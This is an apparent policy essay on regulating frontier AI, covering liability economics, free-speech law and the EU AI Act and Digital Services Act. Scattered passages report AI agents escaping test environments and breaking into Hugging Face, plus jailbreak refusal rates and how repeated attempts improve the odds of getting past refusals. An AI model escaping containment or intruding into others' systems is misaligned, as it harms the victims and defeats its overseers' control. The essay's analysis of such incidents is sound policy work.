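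OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get round its models' training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and nothing else stood in the way, eight tries would give an attacker a better than even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses software that detects abuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. These measures sometimes stop honest people, including those defending their own networks.

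### When the company cannot pay

Companies that have to pay for all the damage they cause have a good reason to prevent it. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when this reason fails. It compares lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

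The formal model is short. A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when the sum of the two costs, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. The company cares about a different sum. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes *y* for its assets and *q* for the chance that victims sue, so that it minimises

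*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

The last term means that the company never pays more than it owns. If *q* is less than one, or *y* is less than *h*, the company will take too little care.

In an invented example, a developer is worth $20 billion, and an accident with its model would do $200 billion of harm. For $0.5 billion, the developer could cut the probability of that accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Society's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $0.4 billion, a saving of $1.6 billion, which is more than three times the cost of the precaution. But the developer can lose at most the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall from $0.2 billion to $0.04 billion. That saves it $0.16 billion, less than a third of what the precaution costs. A company that looks only at its expected costs will not buy the precaution, even if the victims would be certain to sue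 and win.

With these numbers, the developer would need to be worth at least $62.5 billion for the precaution to save it money. Some frontier developers are worth more than that, and Google's parent company could in principle pay the whole $200 billion. But if the chance of a successful lawsuit is below about 31 per cent, even a company able to pay everything saves money by skipping the precaution. That chance could be low, because victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used, and after an epidemic it could be impossible to prove that a model had helped. Market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the share price would probably collapse after such a disaster.

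Shavell's model also explains why lawsuits often fail against platforms, even though platforms can usually afford to pay. Shavell observes that nobody may sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread across many people. If a scam on a social network costs a million people $200 each, the total loss is $200 million, but few victims will hire a lawyer to recover $200. In the United States, Section 230 also blocks many claims against platforms. The argument for rules that apply before harm occurs therefore covers some platform harms too, so it does not justify regulating frontier AI alone.

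Regulation has its own weakness in the model, which is that the regulator does not know how risky each company is and so sets one standard for the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation does better where companies resemble one another or where the threat of lawsuits is very weak, and if that threat is extremely weak, lawsuits add nothing. If it is only somewhat weak, Shavell finds that using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, because fear of being sued leads the riskier companies to do more than the minimum.

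A frontier developer can pay for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face but not for a loss ten times its own worth. This supports a safety standard aimed at the largest harms, while people keep the right to sue over smaller ones.

The probability is the least certain number in the example. If the accident had a 0.01 per cent chance of happening and the precaution cut that to 0.002 per cent, society would save an expected $16 million at a cost of $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs this much and removes four-fifths of the risk is worth buying only if the risk starts above about 0.31 per cent, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster that precisely.

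### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that people who fear such disasters misunderstand how technology changes the world. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. A laboratory may improve its models within months, but hospitals, banks and governments take much longer to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to notice problems and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor still take bias, job losses and the concentration of power seriously.

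They object to focusing on the model mainly because it lacks the context to distinguish good purposes from bad. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would therefore put most defences downstream of the model, for example in email filters and in the security of the systems that attackers target. They call this resilience and prefer it to keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

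Britain's response to the Zero Energy result fits this advice fairly well. Haigh told organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, fix flaws within hours and practise recovering from an attack. He said these measures were not new but had become more urgent. This resilience work would be worthwhile even if the worst forecasts turned out to be wrong.

The point about slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers. A hospital may need years to replace its old computers because it has to consult staff and protect patients, but a criminal gang can try a new tool without those checks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders may get the best tools first, and OpenAI did initially limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But defenders had that head start because a developer chose to restrict its model, and Narayanan and Kapoor would place less of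 the burden on developers.

Resilience also changes who pays. If the main defence is better security at the hospital, the hospital pays to guard against a risk the developer helped to create. This may still be efficient, since the hospital needs protection from human hackers anyway. It seems less fair when the danger comes from a developer's own experiment, as it did for Hugging Face, because the developer could have prevented it more cheaply.

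### Google's division of harms

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) places national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under "frontier AI" and proposes a new industry-funded regulator for them, with federal oversight. It places chatbots and other everyday uses under "widely-deployed AI" and would deal with them mostly through existing law, amended where necessary, on the grounds that using AI does not make an illegal act legal.

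Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that this treats one set of harms as "exceptional" and the other as "familiar", and so steers lawmakers towards the first. Existing laws usually depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but many effects of AI build up without any of these. A search engine or chatbot may summarise a local newspaper's reporting so well that fewer people visit the newspaper's website. The newspaper loses advertising income, even though no single answer has copied an article. Employers may use software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision looks small, but together they shift power away from employees, who may find nothing definite to challenge.

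The objection is strong but partly overstated, because Google does ask for some new law on everyday AI, including federal rules on how chatbots treat children and a duty to mark AI-generated images. But it wants those rules to address outputs and specific harms, and gradual harms are the hardest to find in outputs. Google also has an interest in the matter, since it runs the leading search engine and competes with newspapers for readers' attention.

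In Shavell's terms, the newspaper's problem is that it is very unlikely to sue successfully. It may not even have a legal claim, and it would struggle to prove how many readers it lost to any one product. Under existing law, then, the newspaper in practice bears the loss. A job applicant rejected by software is in much the same position. Rules that apply before harm occurs could help both, but they would concern competition, employment or copyright, and a regulator that tests models for hacking ability would have little to offer.

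Hacker and colleagues make a related criticism of rules that cover only the most advanced models. They cite a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected with the murder of children. They would treat an isolated error like this as an individual injury, however serious, and repeated fabrications by models that millions of people consult as a danger to society. Older models may invent facts more often than new ones, but a law limited to frontier models would not cover them.

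Google's two categories also overlap. Google describes everyday AI as "below the frontier", but companies sell frontier models to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra, the model with the Critical rating, the most capable model the company has "broadly deployed". A single model can therefore help a teenager with homework, draw readers away from a newspaper and, without its safeguards, break into a company's network. Lawmakers can still write separate rules for these harms, but not by sorting the models into two groups.

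## What does free-speech law allow?

American courts would treat a rule about models that break into networks very differently from a rule about models that mislead voters. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the federal government and the states from abridging freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so OpenAI may train a chatbot to avoid a topic, but a state that orders it to do so has to defend the order in court. Judges are also suspicious of laws that force people to speak, and many AI laws require companies to publish something.

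### How American courts sort rules

A rule is content-based if it depends on what someone says, and content-neutral if it restricts speech for reasons unrelated to the message. Many other rules regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Courts apply less strict tests to advertising and other commercial speech, named after the Supreme Court cases *Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985). When a law compels a company to disclose information, the choice of test can decide the case, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

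| Type of rule | Example | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | A ban on chatbots criticising vaccines | Strict scrutiny: the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Fails |
| Content-neutral | A limit on loudspeakers at night | Intermediate scrutiny: the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to | Often survives |
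| Commercial speech | A ban on advertising by an electricity company | *Central Hudson*: the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| Factual disclosure about a product | A list of ingredients | *Zauderer*: the statement is factual and uncontroversial, relates reasonably to the state's interest and is not unduly burdensome | Usually survives |
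| Conduct | A ban on breaking into computers | A rational reason | Almost always survives |

A law's wording alone does not determine how courts classify it. If a law bans "assistance" but a person can break it only by saying certain things, a court may well treat it as a rule on content. Some speech, such as fraud and true threats, has no constitutional protection, so a legislature can ban it both on platforms and in chatbot output.

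### From encryption software to chatbots

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed such software as a munition and told him to get an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, held that source code can be expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It therefore found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint, since Bernstein needed official permission before he could publish and officials had too much discretion over whether to grant it. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, but AI developers can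 still use its reasoning.

That reasoning is hard to extend to a model's weights. The panel limited its holding to source code, which people can read, and programmers don't share ideas by reading billions of weights. Courts that count code as speech have also allowed rules aimed at what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. Still, requiring a licence to publish weights would be the AI rule closest to the one Bernstein fought, and a developer could fairly object if officials could refuse the licence for any reason.

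In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. Legislators had passed them because they believed the companies were suppressing conservative views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinion. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to avoid slurs or to present several sides of a political question, so a law requiring politically balanced answers would be hard to defend. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI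 tool to decide what is hateful.

Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social networks report on how they moderated content. The judges suggested that the state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. But the reports had to follow categories the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges treated the reports as noncommercial speech on contested political subjects and applied strict scrutiny.

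*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a federal law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, where about 170 million people used it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but unanimously upheld it. The Court treated the law as content-neutral because Congress feared that China's government could collect data on those users, a concern unrelated to what anyone posted. Congress also worried that China might covertly shape what Americans saw, which is much closer to a concern about content, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data alone. The same reasoning could support a frontier security law if its security purpose would justify it alone. However, the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the law targeted a company under a foreign adversary's control, which most laws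 on frontier developers do not.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide described earlier, the company asked a trial court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, which left the argument open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question, and Conway's decision does not bind other judges.

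### Whose speech is a model's answer?

Scholars were arguing about this before Conway's ruling. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that a program has no constitutional rights, but argue that its developers may have some and that its users have a right to seek information and to use AI in composing their own speech. Listeners' rights are a much older idea. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling protected the American recipients, whatever rights the foreign publishers had.

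Peter Salib replies, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), that when a model produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer built the model to discuss almost anything and cannot predict what it will write, so the sentence does not express the developer's views, and the user did not write it either. Salib allows that AI may deserve lighter protection because people use it to learn and to speak, but he worries that full protection would make necessary safety laws very hard to pass. A supporter of his view could distinguish *Lamont* because people wrote the pamphlets in that case.

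The argument from listeners' rights seems much stronger for a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions than for an agent's commands. If a state ordered every chatbot to leave out evidence of its governor's corruption, the public would lose the same information whether or not a human had written it. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they sent their commands to machines, and nobody was reading them to learn anything. Even full protection for a chatbot's answers would not exempt developers from regulation, because a state can restrict protected speech if its reason is strong enough and its rule is narrow.

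### Disclosure laws in court

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports xAI's claims that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague.

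In March 2026 a federal trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries would help customers compare models and so were probably commercial speech. xAI had quoted a complaint about biased data as evidence that California wanted to influence models' output. Bernal found that the complaint came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that the statute contained nothing like it. He was inclined to think the law would pass the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually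 win.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal in its challenge to California's AI disclosure law on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026) and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, supports disclosure, arguing that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which also rely on disclosure. xAI filed a separate lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act in April (Tech Jack Solutions, *xAI Takes AI Transparency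 Fight to 9th Circuit*, 2026).

Legislators may learn more about those frontier laws from a recent climate case than from the dispute over training data. On 9 November, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make large companies report the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that a duty to report the emissions of suppliers and customers was probably unconstitutional, as was a separate law on climate-related financial risk. As National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains, that law required predictive and subjective judgements about a company's strategy and future. These findings are preliminary, and a higher court may change them.

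A frontier developer's safety report can contain both kinds of statement: facts about the company's product, such as that a model completed six of ten simulated attacks, and predictions on which experts disagree, such as that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger. A required statement can therefore be too "controversial" for *Zauderer* even when the controversy isn't political.

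States may also lack evidence that safety reports work. The majority in *Sanchez* relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by roughly 7 to 8 per cent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Laws on frontier safety reports are too new for comparable studies, and *Central Hudson* requires a state to show that its rule directly advances its aim. Judge Mark Bennett, who partly dissented, would have blocked the reports that the majority allowed. In his view, a company's statement does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

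### A weapons test and a misinformation report

Suppose a state requires a developer to test, before release, whether its model gives a biology graduate significant help in making a biological weapon, and to send the results to a public agency. The state also requires the developer to publish a report twice a year on how the model handles "misinformation".

Running the test is mainly conduct, like crash-testing a car. Requiring the developer to submit the results compels speech, but the results are facts about its own product, and the developer doesn't have to take a position on politics. A court could still refuse to treat the results as commercial speech because they don't help anyone choose a chatbot. Keeping the results confidential would not necessarily help. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement to report on online risks to children because companies had to give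 opinions on what content was harmful, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

Under strict scrutiny, the state could at least argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on supporting terrorist groups. The ban covered even training the groups to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court accepted that whether the ban applied depended on what the trainers wanted to say, but upheld it under a demanding standard. The state would still have to show that the weapons test was narrow enough.

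The misinformation report is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. To write it, the developer must decide which claims count as misinformation, which is often what people dispute on subjects such as elections and vaccines. *X Corp.* concerned nearly the same kind of report. The state's justification is also weaker, because under *Moody* a state cannot override a company's expressive choices in order to improve the balance of public debate. A company that must regularly explain why its model repeated a disputed claim also has a reason to make the model avoid the subject.

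Small changes in drafting could alter this comparison. If the state made the developer publish its opinion on whether the model threatens humanity, the weapons duty would start to resemble the climate-risk law. If the state made the model refuse every question about viruses, the duty would restrict content and hinder students and doctors. The misinformation duty would be safer if it required the developer only to publish its existing policy on false claims, in its own words. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

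### Proportionality in Europe

European courts are less suspicious of content-based rules than American courts. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the law is clear enough for people to foresee its effects, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so judges weigh the loss of freedom against the benefit and other people's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions. European governments can therefore ban some hate speech that the First Amendment protects. The weapons test would probably meet these conditions without much difficulty. The misinformation report would have a better chance than in the United States, but the law would still have to make clear what counts as misinformation.

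Vagueness is also the main complaint against the Digital Services Act in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025). The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse, but it does not define the term. Most speech that affects civic discourse is lawful, and a platform that fears a large fine has a reason to remove or demote too much of it. The state can then restrict lawful speech through a company without openly banning it.

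The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that regulators should be able to require platforms to target particular content only if it is illegal. For lawful posts, the European Commission could ask only for content-neutral measures, such as a limit on how quickly users can reshare anything. Del Campo and colleagues accept this as a minimum, but they think neutral measures also need strict review. They argue that a city may turn a car lane into a cycle lane because nobody has a fundamental right to drive quickly, but people do have a fundamental right to speak and receive information. They want the Commission to publish a working definition of systemic risk and to interpret each listed risk in line with human rights law.

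### Design rules that are really content rules

Lawmakers cannot directly ban speech that is awful but lawful. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller, who studies platform law at Stanford University, argues that lawmakers often try to suppress such speech through vague duties to improve "design", "systems" or "risk mitigation". She had defended the Digital Services Act as a law about systems, but became less confident in that view after Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, invoked the Act in a letter to Musk about an interview with Donald Trump on X.

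To see how a company might read such laws, Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT what a platform would have to keep from children under the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law. It listed nine categories, including violent content, although the Supreme Court has held that California may not restrict minors' access to violent video games. For the European law, it recommended acting against "harmful" as well as illegal content, and monitoring proactively, despite the EU's ban on general monitoring duties. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence of what a statute means, and Keller acknowledges that some of these may be made up. She worries that compliance staff who read an unclear law under threat of a fine could easily reach the same conclusions.

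She does not object to every design rule. A law can require secure systems, protect privacy or make services work with one another without changing what people may say. One way to apply her distinction is to ask what a company would have to change to comply. A duty to keep agents inside their test environment leads to better barriers and closer monitoring. But a developer may respond to a duty to reduce "harmful persuasion" by making its model less willing to argue for unpopular opinions, even if the statute calls this a safety feature.

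### Free speech and separate statutes

Free-speech law gives legislators a reason to keep duties on frontier AI out of platform law, whichever harms they think are larger. A statute on weapons, intrusions and the containment of agents has a purpose unrelated to anyone's opinions. If its sponsors add a duty about misinformation, they give opponents evidence of a different motive and may endanger the rest of the statute. After *Sanchez*, a lower court has to decide whether California's duty to report a company's own emissions can survive without the duty concerning suppliers and customers. National Law Review notes that California's statute has a clause meant to save the valid parts, but WilmerHale warns that the whole law could be struck down.

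Officials could still use a safety law to control speech later, even if it is separate from the law on platform content. A regulator that can delay a new model has influence over a product that may answer questions from hundreds of millions of people. If the statute defines "safety" loosely, officials could extend it to public confidence in elections or trust in vaccines without asking the legislature, and a developer anxious to launch might change its model's answers to please them. Limiting the statute to a fixed list of dangers, such as help with weapons and attacks on computer systems, would reduce this problem but not remove it. A test for help with biological weapons depends partly on what a model will write about pathogens, so an official may have to decide when teaching biology becomes help with a weapon.

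## Two European laws compared, with ChatGPT under both

The European Union already regulates general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and platforms under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI already had duties under the AI Act for the models behind ChatGPT, so the product now falls under both laws.

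Each law reserves its heaviest duties for a top tier, which consists of very large online platforms and very large online search engines in the DSA and general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in the AI Act.

| | DSA, top tier | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A service with many users in the EU | A model, whatever product contains it |
| Trigger | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or a Commission decision |
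| Systemic risk | No definition, but four listed areas of harm | Large-scale harm from a model's high-impact capabilities |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, keep a public archive of adverts, offer recommendations without profiling, report on moderation | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| Audit | Yearly, by an outside firm that the company selects | No yearly audit, though a code of practice calls for outside evaluators |
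| Researcher access | Yes, including internal data for vetted researchers | No comparable right |
| Timing | From four months after designation, with a new assessment at least yearly | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute line, then duties throughout the model's life |
| Enforcer | The Commission, with help from national regulators | The Commission, through its AI Office |
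| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For any large company, the DSA's maximum fine is twice the AI Act's. The AI Act allows the larger fine when turnover is below €250 million, because its maximum is never less than €15 million, while the DSA's is 6 per cent of turnover. This could matter for a young laboratory with a powerful model and few sales, which the DSA would probably not cover.

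### What "systemic risk" means in each law

According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread through products that other companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

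The DSA does not define systemic risk, as Del Campo and colleagues complain. Article 34 lists four areas that a company must assess: illegal content; fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a fourth area covering gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and people's well-being. A company may have to consider other risks.

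The two laws may mean similar things by systemic risk. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the words "society as a whole" make the AI Act's list almost as open as the DSA's, and that the interests the two laws protect largely overlap. The clearest difference he finds is in how the harm spreads. A platform becomes systemic through its reach, whereas a model can qualify through its capabilities even if it has few customers. If only fifty companies used a model that could break into well-defended networks, it would be a systemic risk under the AI Act but would fall outside the DSA's top tier.

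### Counting operations and counting users

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate that number with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

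6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold, but only about a third of the 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use in their frontier AI laws. The model's developer would face the EU's heaviest duties, but neither state would class the model as a frontier model. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the two states' threshold at about 42 trillion.

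The formula is rough. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The formula also leaves out later rounds of training, whereas the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's binding articles) include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. That answers one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds, but not their point about computing time spent on each response.

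When negotiators agreed on the line in December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically meet it. Fortune described the threshold as operations per second, but the law uses the total number of operations, however long they take. Meeting the line creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the line on other grounds, such as its number of registered business users.

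A threshold based on users is easier to understand than one based on computing operations, but counting users takes time. A service must first attract 45 million users, and the Commission then relies on figures that the company publishes. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That was well over twice the threshold, but the Commission did not designate the service until eleven months later, and the new duties will not apply until January 2027.

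### The Code of Practice and the powers of August 2026

The AI Act requires developers in the top tier to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those in the top tier.

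Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the Act, and one that does not must show compliance in another adequate way. Most of the best-known developers signed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept, tests each model against it, and sends the AI Office a report before release. The developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is close to fixed, and its dangers are unrelated to anyone's opinions, except for manipulation, which brings back the free-speech problem.

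Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own examination of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk (or, in the last resort, to withdraw the model) and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

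The Commission's AI Office began by writing to the largest developers to ask about their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described both as obligations under the Act. On outside testers, she went slightly further than the Act, whose recitals allow internal or external testing, while the Code asks for outside testers, with some exceptions.

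On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, about agents that had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had done this before breaking into Hugging Face. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which is a serious problem for a law that depends on their reports.

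### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives only the user threshold as the basis for all three decisions. Search Engine Journal cites OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT search, an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, which is about three and a half times the threshold. The figure excludes people who used ChatGPT without its search feature.

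The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT decides when a question calls for a web search, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer with links. Under a recital of the AI Act, a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer may count as a search engine under the DSA. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", meaning that it both converses and searches, and that the searching is enough to qualify it as a search engine. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that OpenAI did not dispute the description.

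Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" differently, to mean a mixture of search engine and platform. ChatGPT users can build and share their own versions of it, called custom GPTs, which resembles an app store. They would also count ChatGPT as a search engine when it answers from memory, since training has compressed much of the internet into the model and people look things up with it as they would with a search engine. That is true of many questions, but much less so when someone asks for a poem or talks about a divorce. Their paper also identifies a problem with the DSA's wording, because the law counts a search engine's users as people who see information it has "indexed", and a model without web access has no index in the ordinary sense.

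Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label carries a host's protection from liability, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output comes from a third party. A court might well have rejected that implication, but it would have given OpenAI a useful argument for immunity. The search-engine label mostly avoids this problem.

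### Is the chat a "related system"?

Politico's reporters, whose article Stan summarises, gave an example of how narrow the designation may be. The DSA's strictest rules should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. They may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for and the chatbot gets something wrong, although that discussion seems more likely to change a vote.

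Whether the rules cover ChatGPT's chat function depends on Article 34, which requires a designated company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. The designation decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves the question open.

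The technical facts favour a broad reading. The same model holds the conversation, determines whether to search, generates the search queries and writes the answer, so assessing the search feature requires examining the model. It is harder to argue that a conversation without a search is part of the service. The Commission has left out part of a product before, when it designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages.

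MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave a gap. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped write the DSA, has complained that ChatGPT is much more than a search engine and that some of its risks escape the strictest duties, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*. If the Commission leaves the phrase undefined, each company will decide for itself where the boundary lies. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X left its chatbot Grok out of three annual risk reports, and she wants the Commission to set clear limits on what a company may omit.

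### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

ChatGPT has had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. From January 2027 OpenAI must also assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of its adverts, offer a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, and report on moderation twice a year.

Some of these duties fit a chatbot awkwardly. Olaizola Rosenblat gives the example of the duty on profiling. On a social network, a user can switch from a personalised feed to a chronological one. ChatGPT gives a single written answer, in which it is hard to see what the system ranked above what. OpenAI could let users turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and that might be enough to comply. But within one conversation a user may mention a job, an illness and a political opinion. The model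 will use all of them in its next answer, and a chatbot that ignored them would be of little use.

The advertising archive raises a different difficulty. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. They appear below the answers and depend on the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat would like OpenAI to publish these for each advert, because they would reveal whether a company had asked to advertise to people describing symptoms of an illness. The DSA requires disclosure when an advert targets particular groups of users, but OpenAI could argue that a topic is not a group.

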